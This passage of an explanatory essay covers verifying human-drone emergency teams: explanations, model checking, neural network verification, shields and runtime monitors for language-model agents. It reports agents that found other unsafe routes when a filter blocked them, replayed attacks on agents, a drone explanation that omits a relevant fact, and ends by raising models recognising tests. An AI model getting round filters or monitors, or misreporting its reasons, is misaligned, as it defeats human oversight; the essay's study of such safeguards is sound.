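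In the hangar case, the button would give the accurate answer that the drone proposed the hangar because the hangar had the higher utility. The answer would omit the relevant fact, the heat reading, because it played no part in the choice. Someone who already suspected the omission could ask whether the drone had detected anybody, but the commander had no reason to suspect it.

Other agents have no readable beliefs or goals, so anyone explaining their decisions has to infer their purposes from what they do. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that records, over many observations of an agent, how often each action leads from one state to another. The agent's "intention" to do something is the probability that it ends up doing it from its present state. This allows answers like "the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions".

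The number depends on both what the agent chooses and what its surroundings allow. Suppose drone A heads for base 90 per cent of the time, but strong wind lets it arrive on only half of those attempts. Drone B heads for base half the time and arrives on 90 per cent of its attempts. Both have an intention of 0.45, although A tries to reach base much more often. Montese proposes comparing the number with the highest value the agent could reach by always choosing the best action for that purpose. This is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so A, unlike B, is close to its limit.

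Montese also wants to explain how an agent ranks several purposes. For example, a car that brakes while changing lanes may have intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, then prioritized safety when another car cut in. A commander would want the same kind of explanation from a drone that drops a task, but the work on priorities is still in progress.

### Do explanations change what people do?

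Tests with people have often been small. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010) compared four ways of explaining an agent's behaviour with 20 users in a fire-fighting training exercise, according to Abeywickrama and Ramchurn. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza and colleagues, 2013) found with 17 participants that completeness did more than soundness to give users an accurate picture of a system. A counterexample is sound, since everything in it is true of the model, but it is incomplete because it covers only one run. If the finding carries over to counterexamples, they are weak in the property that does more to help users understand a system.

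Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, ran a larger study on a problem similar to the drone team's. Each of the 72 participants searched 14 offices for victims with two simulated firefighting robots. For each difficult decision, such as whether to send firefighters in, the robot estimated how morally sensitive the situation was, from 0 to 6. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and left the others to the participant, who could always override this allocation.

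The researchers derived the estimates from a survey of 54 people. For rescuing a critically injured victim far from the source of a fire, with the temperature above the safety threshold, the score was

6.47 − 0.05 × R

where R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. With 50 minutes left, the score is 3.97. The less autonomous robot left such a decision to the participant, because its limit was 3.5, while the more autonomous one decided for itself, because its limit was 5.0.

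Every participant learned the score and who would decide. A third learned nothing more, another third also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, contributed to the score, and the rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions left to the participant | 71% | 19% |
| Average moral trust, from 0 to 7 | 5.81 | 5.44 |
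| Average score for meaningful human control | 51% | 47% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust or on the score for human control, but it had a weak overall association with behaviour. Participants who saw consequences overrode the robot's allocation more often than the others, mostly to take a decision themselves. With the more autonomous robot, this difference grew as the decisions became more sensitive.

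Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on more moral responsibility when they see what might happen. This is plausible, and several participants gave human responsibility as their reason. But taking more decisions doesn't mean that people make better ones. The type of explanation made no difference to the share of victims rescued, though most participants rescued everyone, so the study could hardly have detected an improvement.

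Two other results raise concerns about relying on a commander to step in. Only 53 per cent of participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one left them almost four times as many decisions as the other did. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision that the researchers thought a person should make, participants took it over only 27 per cent of the time.

The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and 51 of the 72 were between 25 and 34. Experienced fire officers might behave differently. The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand before the study, knowing what could happen in the game. A real drone could warn of an injury in the hangar only if its engineers had connected the heat camera to its list of consequences, which they failed to do.

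The lack of an effect on trust is not necessarily a problem, because a safety case depends more on whether people override bad proposals and accept good ones than on how much they trust the system. *Explainability in Robotics* counts greater trust as a benefit of explanation, but a commander who trusted the drone's proposal more would have been even less likely to question it.

### One crash, five questions

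The people who ask about the hangar need different things, and standards for transparency make similar distinctions.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which rule or number led to the proposal? | A trace with the causes marked, and the model |
| Silver commander | What could happen at each site? | A few words before the decision |
| Accident investigator | Who detected, sent and decided what, and when? | A time-stamped record of the actual flight |
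| Mechanic | Why did it hit the building I was in, and could it happen again? | A plain account from someone who can answer questions |
| Certifier | Are the team's explanations accurate in every situation? | Formulae about the explanations, and tests with users |

The drone study helps the engineer, but the commander can't use the same material because there isn't time to read it while a drone is failing. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn mention work by Li and colleagues (2020) that takes this into account. That work describes an explanation by its content, effect and cost, and uses probabilistic model checking to find the best one for a human operator. In some situations, the best choice could be to give a single warning and leave the rest of the explanation until after the landing.

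A model checker produces runs that could happen, so a trace in which the drone withholds the heat reading shows only that the design allowed it. To establish that the drone did withhold the reading, an investigator needs the messages and sensor readings from the actual flight, including readings the drone did not use.

The mechanic is asking partly about the drone and partly about the people who deployed it. A list of utilities might even hurt the mechanic more, since it would show that the program compared two buildings without accounting for who was inside. The emergency service has to explain why the engineers left out the heat camera and what it will do about the omission, neither of which is in any trace.

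For the certifier, an explanation is one more output that can be wrong. The verdict in the drone study does not steer the drone, so a modelling mistake could produce a drone that gives one reason and acts on another. Model checking can test part of this:

AG (drone gives "intruder" as its reason → drone has detected an intruder)

This prevents the drone from reporting an intruder that isn't there, but a true reason may still not fully explain the refusal. If the battery was also low, the drone would have refused manual control even without the intruder, and a commander who waited for the intruder to leave would be refused again. The certifier can ask for another formula that requires the drone to report every reason for refusal that applies at the time.

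## Does a proof about the model hold for the real team?

Even if the engineers repair every faulty formula and MCMAS finds them all true, the result describes a model, while a certificate would cover people and drones over a real disaster area. An argument from one to the other needs five premises:

1. The model satisfies the formulae.
2. The formulae say what the norms require.
3. The model includes every relevant behaviour of the system.
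4. The surroundings and the people stay within the assumptions.
5. The checker is correct.

Therefore the real team complies with the norms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Running MCMAS supports only the claim that the model satisfies the formulae, and only if the checker is correct. The argument's other claims need evidence from other sources.

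A model-checking result also applies only to the version of the model that was checked. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) examined his restaurant's payment software, which must keep a till, a card terminal and a payment processor consistent while customers tap cards and staff cancel sales. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. A patch removed the original counterexamples, but the new check exposed a bookkeeping defect in the patch itself. Likewise, after any change to the drone model, the engineers should recheck all 31 formulae, not just the one that failed.

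### Testing the formulae

In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that it was not yet possible to turn written standards directly into formal specifications that a tool could check. Somebody has to translate, and small shifts in meaning are easy to miss. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, want to show that an agent never believes that something bad is happening. Their formula is

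G B not bad

which requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. A drone with no belief either way about intruders would satisfy the English sentence but not the formula. The formula is the stricter of the two, so the slip does no harm here, but it could as easily have gone the other way.

The most direct test is to have someone who knows the norm review the formula. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software for which AI agents wrote both the code and the specifications. An automatic prover proved all 49,280 required statements. One program nevertheless combined the right inputs in the wrong order when computing its encryption keys. The proofs were still correct because no specification covered the order. The mistake was discovered when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, which other people had written from the same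 standard.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a panel of language models that audits specifications, and treats the panel's verdicts as evidence rather than proof. Human reviewers can also miss things, so the same caution should apply to their verdicts.

Engineers can also test a formula on cases where people already agree on the verdict. Another program in Philipp's collection encoded messages correctly for the smallest setting of an encryption scheme but wrongly for larger ones, so only the published test values for the larger settings revealed the error. For the drone team, emergency officers could label a set of runs as acceptable or unacceptable before anyone evaluates the formulae on them. The runs would have to be varied. Without one in which the drone rightly refuses manual control, they could not expose the flaw in formula 11, which counts every refusal as a violation.

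Webster and colleagues planted errors in an aircraft's turn to the right, which tests whether the formulae detect faults. Dubray tried something similar with 101 recorded steps of the payment software. He removed two rules, one at a time, from his reference models, and each time exactly the three steps that depended on the missing rule failed. In the drone model, an engineer could delete the rule against manual control during an emergency and check whether any of the 31 formulae then fails.

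A broken version that passes does not always mean the specification is weak. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports a test in which verification rejected 396 of 492 altered versions of verified programs. Some of the 96 that passed were harmless because the change did not affect the result. Others were serious, including versions of a proof checker that could print "verified" after rejecting a proof. Someone therefore has to explain why each altered version passed.

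Some tools can also fail to reach a verdict. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a system that found counterexamples for eight of 11 planted bugs. The other three remained among the statements it could neither prove nor refute. MCMAS always reaches a verdict if it finishes, but a certifier who receives results from other tools should not count "undecided" as a pass.

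### Which formulae carry over

Every model leaves things out, and the effect on a proof depends on what the omission does to the set of possible runs. Suppose a model meets three conditions:

- the real starting state has a matching state where the model starts;
- whenever the real system can take a step, the model can take a matching step;
- matching states agree on every fact that the formulae mention.

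Every real run then has a counterpart in the model, though the model may also have extra runs. So if an "on all paths" formula holds in the model, it also holds for the real team. An "on some path" formula may hold in the model but not for the real team, because the run that makes it true may be one of the extras. An "on all paths" formula is therefore guaranteed to carry over only if it applies "not" to nothing but simple facts, since negating "on all paths" produces an "on some path" claim.

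Two models with three states each show the difference. The landing model starts in "flying" and the control model in "autopilot".

| | Landing | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the model | flying → hovering or landed; hovering → landed; landed → landed | autopilot → request; request → autopilot or manual; manual → autopilot |
| Step the real drone can't take | flying → landed | request → manual |
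| Formula | AF landed | EF manual |
| Verdict for the model | True | True |
| Verdict for the real drone | True | False |

In one case, the real drone always hovers before it lands, but still lands on every run. In the other, perhaps because of a software fault, the real drone rejects every request, so the commander can never get the control that seemed possible in the model.

Leaving out a step that the real drone can take is more dangerous than adding one it can't. If a gust can send a hovering drone back to flying and the model omits that step, the real drone could alternate between the two states forever, even though "AF landed" is true of the model. An added step would at worst cause a false alarm, with a counterexample that nobody can reproduce.

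A rule can be vacuously true because its trigger never occurs, so the usual remedy is to also check "EF trigger", which is true if the trigger occurs on some path. But if the model has runs that the real team lacks, the check may pass even though the real team never reaches the trigger. A recorded flight in which the trigger occurs is better evidence. Extra moves in the model also matter when proving that the commander has a strategy. If the extra moves belong to the drone, the strategy has to work against more behaviour than the real drone can produce, so the proof still holds for the real team. Extra moves for the commander could supply a strategy that no real commander has.

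The drone study's model includes some extra runs, such as those where a commander keeps asking for control. It also omits some runs that could happen on a real flight, because reports in the model never arrive late and the fairness conditions exclude permanent breakdowns in the first team. So even the "on all paths" results apply only to flights without such delays or breakdowns.

### When the model repeats the programmer's mistake

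Engineers often can't see what their model omits, because they made the same assumption when they designed the system. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) gives an example from a machine-checked proof that a small JavaScript engine never crashes. The engine writes new machine code as it runs. Some processors may keep using an old copy of the instructions until the program requests a refresh, and that request can fail. The engine didn't check whether the request succeeded, but the proof still passed because the model left out old copies. Once the model included them, the proof failed, and the failure showed which code needed to change.

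An AI agent based on a different language model from the one that wrote the engine had noticed the omission within minutes. Ebner recommends asking whether each omission from a model is conservative, meaning that the model still allows everything that could happen in the real system. For the drone team, the omissions to check would include late messages, missed intruders and gusts of wind.

Tests can share a mistake with the system as well. Dubray's recorded runs came from an emulator of the payment processor. One query to the processor's test service showed that real replies had a different format, so a recovery procedure in the software could never run. Tests with the emulator could not have revealed this because the emulator contained the same misreading as the software. The simulated flights that corrected the model of an unmanned aircraft's turns were more useful because the simulator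 did not share the model's error.

### Checking the program itself

One way to address doubts about the model is to check the agent program directly, as Agent JPF does, but this is slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which the model checker SPIN took 65 seconds to check a property and Agent JPF took nine hours.

The program's surroundings still need a model. Dennis and colleagues keep it simple by separating discrete decisions from continuous control. In their satellites, a control system works with quantities such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, and an agent reasons about facts such as "a thruster is broken". An abstraction engine between them converts the numbers into facts. To check the agent, they leave out the control system and give the agent every combination of facts it could receive. Each time their rescue robot looks at a square, for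 example, the checker tries both "human here" and "nobody here". The check is conservative because it includes sequences of facts that no real building would produce.

The proof covers the agent's choices for any input it receives. Control engineers have to show separately that the motors carry out those choices, and someone also has to check the conversion between the agent and the controller. If the abstraction engine reports a thruster as broken only after it has failed to fire, the satellite could be lost even if the agent reasons perfectly and the controller follows every command.

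Another approach is to generate the model automatically. vGOAL is a language for describing agents by their beliefs, goals and decision rules. Yang and Holvoet's translator starts from the agents' initial beliefs and goals, uses the language's rules to find every possible next state, and repeats this until it has followed every possible execution. It then passes the model to NuSMV or to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Yang and Holvoet prove that the model can match every step of the program and the program every step of the model, a relation called bisimulation. This means that formulae about what happens on some path, as well as those about all paths, carry over from the model to the program.

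The proof is about the translation algorithm, so a coding mistake in the translator could still make the program differ from the model. The proof also doesn't show that the machines running the program will behave as it specifies.

Yang and Holvoet tested the translator on three mobile robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse.

| | One delivery per robot | Three deliveries per robot |
|---|---|---|
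| States | 1,799 | 45,743 |
| Time to build the model for NuSMV | 90 seconds | Almost 7 hours |
| Time to check two properties in NuSMV | 1.7 seconds | 24 minutes |

MCMAS checked the far larger drone model in seconds, but people wrote that model by hand. A certifier may have to choose between a large model of uncertain accuracy and a small one that provably matches the software. For decisions about who controls a drone, the small model seems to be better evidence. Neither approach shows whether a model matches the commanders, because they have no program to translate into one.

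### Assumptions about the rest of the team

Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with a team one member at a time. The engineer proves what each member does if the others behave in a stated way, and then combines the results. Dennis and colleagues apply it to two rescue robots, a searcher that looks for a trapped person and a lifter that removes rubble:

- by model checking, if the searcher believes it has found a person, it eventually sends the lifter the position;
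- by assumption, every message that the searcher sends arrives;
- by model checking, if the lifter receives the position, it eventually believes that the person is free.

Therefore, if the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. Each check is much smaller than a check of both robots together, and the assumption about the radio is now listed, so a certifier can ask for evidence of it.

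The proof that the robot finds the person on a grid of nine squares assumes that the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the person stays in the same square. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because a person who moves could always be somewhere else when the robot arrives. That assumption is reasonable for someone under a collapsed wall, but not for a dazed survivor who can walk.

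The method can fail if the assumptions are circular. For example, two drones may each be guaranteed to reveal their route once the other has, yet both could wait forever. To rule this out, an engineer has to show that one of them reveals its route without waiting.

In a mixed team, some of the assumptions are about people, for instance that the silver commander responds to a failing drone at the next step. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* leaves tests with users to future work, so the drone study provides no evidence for these assumptions.

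### From "never" to a number

No commander answers every request in time, so a proof that needs this assumption strictly applies to nobody. Probabilistic model checking allows for occasional failure. The model becomes a Markov chain, in which each step has a probability and the probabilities of all the steps out of a state add up to 1. The requirement sets a limit in place of "never":

P≤0.01 [F collision]

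This means that the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 1 per cent.

The calculation is exact, but the result depends on the probabilities that the engineer enters. Suppose two commanders watch the same drone, a mission produces 20 warnings, and the drone has a collision only if both commanders miss the same warning. If each misses a warning with probability e, independently of the other, the probability of a collision during the mission is

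1 − (1 − e²)²⁰

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real commanders.

| Error rate | Probability of a collision | Within the 1 per cent limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Each misses 1 per cent of warnings, independently | 0.2% | Yes |
| Each misses 5 per cent, independently | 4.9% | No |
| One misses 5 per cent, and the other also misses half of those | 39.7% | No |

Multiplying the error rate by five multiplies the risk by about 24, because the formula squares the rate. Correlation between the commanders' mistakes raises the risk further, and their mistakes probably are correlated if both are at the end of the same long shift and looking at the same cluttered screen.

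The engineer can also work back from the limit to find how often each commander can miss a warning. If the commanders' mistakes are independent, the design meets the limit as long as each misses no more than about 2.2 per cent of warnings. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence, a commander would have to respond to 133 independent test warnings without missing one. The certifier could request these tests, but they would have to resemble a real mission, and testing each commander separately could not show whether the two tend to fail together.

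Software can introduce wrong probabilities even when no one has misjudged the people involved. Yang and Holvoet's published algorithm assigns 1 to any action with no listed probability, then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. If success and failure were separate actions and an engineer listed only success, at 0.9, the model would use 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent, which would make the robots look much worse than they are. Listing only failure would make them look better than they are.

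### Results that others can check

When a model checker finds an "on all paths" formula true, it produces no run to inspect, so a bug in the checker could cause a wrong verdict that nobody notices. A certificate, here meaning data that lets a simpler program confirm the result, removes much of this risk.

For a "never" formula, the certificate can be a set of states that includes the starting state, has no step leading out of it and contains no bad state. In the repaired team of one drone and one commander, the five joint states other than (Avoid, Manual) form such a set. A short program can confirm this by checking each step from those five states once. The program needs no information about how the model checker found them.

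Many tools pass part of their work to a solver, a program that looks for values of variables that meet a list of conditions. The tool may ask, for instance, whether any bad run of up to 50 steps exists. If the solver finds suitable values, they describe the run. If it answers that none exist, there is nothing to inspect unless it also supplies a certificate. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* illustrates this with four conditions on two yes-or-no variables:

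1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two further lines, each with the numbers of the lines it relies on:

5. x (from 1 and 2). If x were false, line 1 would make y true, and line 2 would fail.
6. Contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4). Since x is true, line 3 makes y true, and line 4 fails.

The program that checks the certificate only follows the numbers and never searches, so it can be small enough for engineers to verify it too.

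Philipp reports errors that let false results through in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the proof checkers, drat-trim, read −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base eight, and so accepted a "proof" that a consistent set of conditions was contradictory. One of the solvers, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, and produced a valid proof about a different problem from its input. A program that checks certificates therefore has to read the original problem directly.

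None of this is evidence of a fault in MCMAS. A certifier could still ask the engineers to run a second checker on the drone model. The comparison might also show whether both tools parse the brackets in the launch formula the same way.

### When a premise is only probable

A certifier will rarely be sure of all five premises. Suppose the engineers are 95 per cent confident in the formulae, 95 per cent in the model, 90 per cent in the assumptions about people and surroundings, and 99 per cent in the checker. Their doubts total 21 per cent, so they can be at least 79 per cent confident that the team complies. This is a minimum because the team may comply even if one of the premises is false. Multiplying the four figures gives 80 per cent, but that is correct only if the doubts are independent. Dubray's emulator shows why they may not be, since one misreading can undermine both a system and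 the tests of it.

Such figures are partly judgement, especially for the formulae, but they show where more work would help. If the engineers have proved a collision risk of at most 1 per cent and are 95 per cent confident in everything the proof depends on, they can guarantee only that the risk is at most about 6 per cent. They must add the 5 per cent chance that something the proof depends on is wrong, because they would then have no bound on the risk and must allow for the worst. Lowering the proved figure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the total only from 6 to about 5 per cent. Another week of watching commanders respond to warnings would probably help more.

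Engineers often can't justify a figure for how likely a premise is to hold, so they have to state the premise as a condition of the claim. For example, if they prove that manual control never coincides with an emergency, they can claim this only for real flights in which reports arrive without delay and the drone detects every intruder. If radio tests then show that 2 per cent of reports arrive late, the engineers can't simply call the claim 98 per cent reliable, because it doesn't cover flights with late reports, where a handover can go wrong.

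## When the decision-maker is a learned model

To check a drone with MCMAS, someone first has to write down the rules the drone uses to decide. A neural network has no such rules to copy into a model. Its behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, that a training program adjusted until the outputs were good enough. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* that MCMAS did not support learned models in 2023, though they mention early tools for neural networks. Researchers can now verify some small networks, and they can guarantee some properties of larger ones without verifying the networks themselves.

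### Too many inputs, and no list of actions

An agent in ISPL has a short list of local states, and its protocol gives the actions open to it in each one. A drone that steers by camera has far too many possible inputs to list this way. A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades can take 2³²⁷⁶⁸ different values, while the drone study's whole model has about 2¹²⁹ reachable states. A decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, can store even a set this large compactly if the set is regular. But a network's choice depends on weighted sums over all the pixels, and these generally don't reduce to a small diagram.

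Model checking suits language models even less well. Suppose the emergency service replaces its planning agent with a large language model, a network trained on text, and lets it use the route planner and the radio. Commanders can phrase a request in any words, so nobody can list all the possible inputs. The model can also combine its tools in ways no protocol anticipates. Its next step may depend on the whole conversation, and the same conversation can lead to different plans because the software usually picks each word partly at random.

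### Small networks inside the model

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes early work from 2020 by Akintunde and colleagues on agents that used a neural network only to perceive and chose their actions by ordinary rules. They checked these agents against formulae in ATL, the logic of strategic ability.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verified teams in which neural networks make the decisions and carry a memory from one step to the next. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs the larger of that sum and zero. With one yes-or-no variable per unit per step, the network can be written as linear inequalities, and a solver can search for values that break the rule being checked. A network of 64 units over ten steps needs up to 640 such variables, so the researchers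 first try a method that needs less computation and tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take.

Their own small example shows how the cheap method can fail. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a memory z that starts at 0. At every step it computes

a = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

new z = max(0, a − b + old z)

The requirement is that z is at most 2 after three steps. It holds because a is never larger than b, so z stays at 0. The faster method can't prove this because it combines the highest a, which is 1, with the lowest b, which is 0, although no inputs produce both. It therefore calculates that z can grow by 1 per step and reach 3. The solver can prove the requirement because it keeps track of how a and b depend on the same inputs.

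The largest network tested has two layers of 32 units and lands a simulated spacecraft. Checking the craft's tilt at the tenth step took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 for the best earlier method. In the tests with teams of two or four agents, each agent's network had 16 units, and the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

For rules with no time limit, the problem is undecidable (no program can settle every case), so the tool sometimes returns "unknown". It can still prove that such a rule holds by finding a set of safe states that includes the start and that no step leaves. In under 12 seconds, it proved that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever under a simplified version of the physics. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, it settled only two of four versions of the rule within 10,000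 seconds. Both networks have 32 units, so the number of units is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools on 12 standard cases in which a neural network controls a machine. Their own tool calculates, for each time step, a box that is certain to contain every state the machine could be in. If no box touches the unsafe region, the machine is safe at those steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the box also contains states that the machine can't reach. The requirements hold in eight of the 12 cases, and the tool proved this for six of those eight.

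One of the two cases the tool could not verify was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. None of the six tools could prove that it reaches its target height within five seconds. Its network has three layers of 64 units, but the tool took only 3.5 seconds to verify a network of the same size that controls the orientation of a rigid body. Most of the imprecision in these cases came from the physics. In one network of 500 units, only seven could switch between their two conditions during the first pass, so the other 493 were no harder to analyse than ordinary arithmetic. These proofs cover only the sampled moments, which are up to a second apart.

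Cameras also make verification harder because someone has to model what they might see. For an emergency braking system, Akinwande and colleagues used a second network that generates pictures from the distance to an obstacle and four other numbers. A proof covers only the pictures this network can generate. An earlier method did not determine whether 38.7 per cent of the combinations of distance and speed were safe.

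Much larger networks appear in the annual verification competition, including one with 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). But the properties checked there concern a single use of a network, for example that small changes to a picture don't change its label, rather than what a drone does over the next ten seconds. The competition also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. The two in one benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters because their designers kept them shallow and narrow. Another benchmark, which includes transformers that generate images, has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but they take only five inputs. A language model with ten billion parameters is more than 70 times larger than the largest network in the competition.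 So a certifier can reasonably ask for a proof about a small network that keeps a drone level, but not about a language model that plans the mission.

### A filter between the learner and the motors

An engineer can avoid having to predict what a network will do by assuming that it may do anything. In ISPL, this means a protocol that allows every action in every state. If an "on all paths" formula is still true, it holds whatever the network has learned. Few useful rules hold under this assumption, since a drone that may do anything may also climb forever. The engineer therefore adds a component, called a shield, that blocks some of the proposed actions before they reach the motors, and verifies the shield instead.

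Take the rule that a drone must not fly above 500 feet:

AG (height ≤ 500)

Suppose a learned model pilots a drone that can climb at 0, 10 or 20 feet per step and can't descend. At each step the model raises the rate by 10, keeps it or lowers it by 10, within those limits, and the drone then climbs at the new rate. The obvious filter blocks any action that would put the drone above 500 feet at the next step.

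| Height and climb rate now | Proposed action | Result | Obvious filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 feet, 20 per step | Keep the rate | 500 feet, climbing at 20 | Allows | Blocks |
| 480 feet, 20 per step | Lower the rate | 490 feet, climbing at 10 | Allows | Allows |
| 500 feet, 20 per step | Keep the rate | 520 feet | Blocks | Never arises |
| 500 feet, 20 per step | Lower the rate | 510 feet | Blocks | Never arises |

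The obvious filter looks only one action ahead, so it can let the drone reach 500 feet while still climbing at 20 feet per step, where every action breaks the rule. The rescue robot's consequence engine had the same weakness. To build the shield, the engineer starts with the set of states above 500 feet and works backwards, adding any state in which every action leads into the set. Here the search adds only one state, 500 feet at 20 feet per step, and stops. The shield blocks every action that leads into the set. Every state outside the set has at least one action that stays outside, so a drone that starts outside obeys the rule with any pilot, even one that picks actions at random.

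This proof depends on how the drone moves. If a gust could lift it by ten feet at any step, the search would add every state, because the drone can't descend and enough gusts would carry it past 500 feet. The engineer would have to make the drone able to descend or justify a limit on the gusts.

According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing shields typically assume that such facts are known, but they seldom are. The paper's method uses a range for each probability, such as the chance of a gust, and requires the rule to hold with a chosen probability even in the worst case. The resulting shield allows exactly the ways of acting that are safe in this sense. If the ranges come from sampled data, the guarantee holds only with high confidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and correct, useful abstractions of the surroundings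 among the open problems.

Teams raise a further problem, because an action may be safe only if nobody else does the same. Suppose two drones wait at opposite ends of a narrow gap and can't communicate. Either may enter, but not both. If each has its own shield, one of the shields must forbid entry even when the other drone would have waited. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports tests in which the best separate shields had no collisions and the agents still did well at reaching their goals.

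Filters can also work on language-model agents if the engineer can list the tools they use. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which takes rules about the order of actions and restricts the text that the model generates so that its actions comply. On the paper's benchmarks, the agents complied 100 per cent of the time and did no harm. A working filter should produce full compliance because it removes the violations itself, so the more informative result is that the agents were at least as useful as agents under other safeguards.

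A less encouraging result appears in a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a filter blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring

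safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no rule broken / all tasks

Blocking the drone team's route through a no-fly zone achieves little if the next route is also dangerous or the medical supplies never arrive. The result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs replication.

### What a monitor can detect

A runtime monitor can work without a model of the learner, just as the air traffic monitor worked without a model of the pilots. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, recommends monitors for systems that contain a language model because verifying such a system as a whole in advance is currently impractical.

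Unlike model checkers, monitors can observe only the beginning of a run. In the table, F≤60 means "within 60 seconds".

| Rule for one flight | Can a finite record prove it broken? | Can a finite record prove it kept? |
|---|---|---|
| G (height ≤ 500) | Yes | No |
| F landed | No | Yes |
| G (ordered to land → F landed) | No | No |
| G (ordered to land → F≤60 landed) | Yes | No |

The monitor can never report that an "eventually" rule has been broken, because a circling drone may still land. The third rule is the hardest to monitor, because a landing satisfies it for one order but the next order requires another landing. A 60-second deadline solves this problem, but someone then has to justify choosing 60 seconds. After the flight, an investigator can treat the record as complete and count a missing landing as a failure, but by then it is too late to intervene.

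For language-model agents, the rules often have to mention particular people or files. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a temporal logic that allows this, along with time limits. In such a logic, a rule for the planning agent might be

G, for all x and y: (agent sends record x to person y → a commander approved sending x to y in the past 10 minutes)

Without x and y, approval for one casualty's record would cover everyone else's. The rule depends only on what has already happened, so the monitor can check it at the moment of sending, and the engineer can use the result to hold the message back.

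The study replayed recorded attacks on agents through an existing monitor, MonPoly. Replay makes comparisons fair because every set of rules is tested on the same behaviour. But a recorded agent can't react to a block, and in the transaction study, so few tasks were completed safely because of how the agents reacted to blocks.

Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37 per cent, leaving about a third. The guarantees also cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

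Part of the difficulty is turning text into facts. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation as a run and converts each message into yes-or-no facts before checking the rules. In a drone team, such a program would have to decide whether "fine, if you must" from a tired commander counts as approval. If it decides wrongly, the monitor checks a correct formula against false facts. Some requirements don't fit yes-or-no facts. For example, "at most one false alarm per hundred messages over the last hour" requires counting, so it needs a richer language.

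### Language models as translators

Verified networks, shields and monitors all need formulae, which language models can draft from written policies. Agent-C's developers used them this way. The drafts can be unreliable. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations had the right meaning. At those rates, about eight to 11 of the drone study's 31 formulae would be correct. The benchmark tested translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, so the rate for temporal logic may differ, and newer models may do better.

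Far more of the translations are grammatical than correct, so a checker will often accept a wrong one without any warning. Take the rule "if the drone loses contact, it must land within 60 seconds", and two formulae that differ only in their brackets:

G (contact lost → F≤60 landed)

(G contact lost) → F≤60 landed

The first formula is right. The second applies only if contact is lost at every moment of the flight, so it is true of any drone that had contact at take-off. An engineer can show the mistake with the example of a drone that loses contact after five minutes and then circles for an hour. The second formula is true of that flight, although the first is false.

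People make such mistakes too, as the brackets in the drone study's launch formula suggest. A translator that got 95 per cent of formulae right would have only a 20 per cent chance of getting all 31 right if its mistakes were independent, so a certifier should want evidence for each formula as well as an average score. Dantas and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the present figures. They give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers.

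### Tests that the model may recognise

Behavioural tests examine the trained model itself, with its real tools and requests in ordinary language. They can reveal failures that no formula covers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models this way. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists audits before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring during use and investigating incidents.

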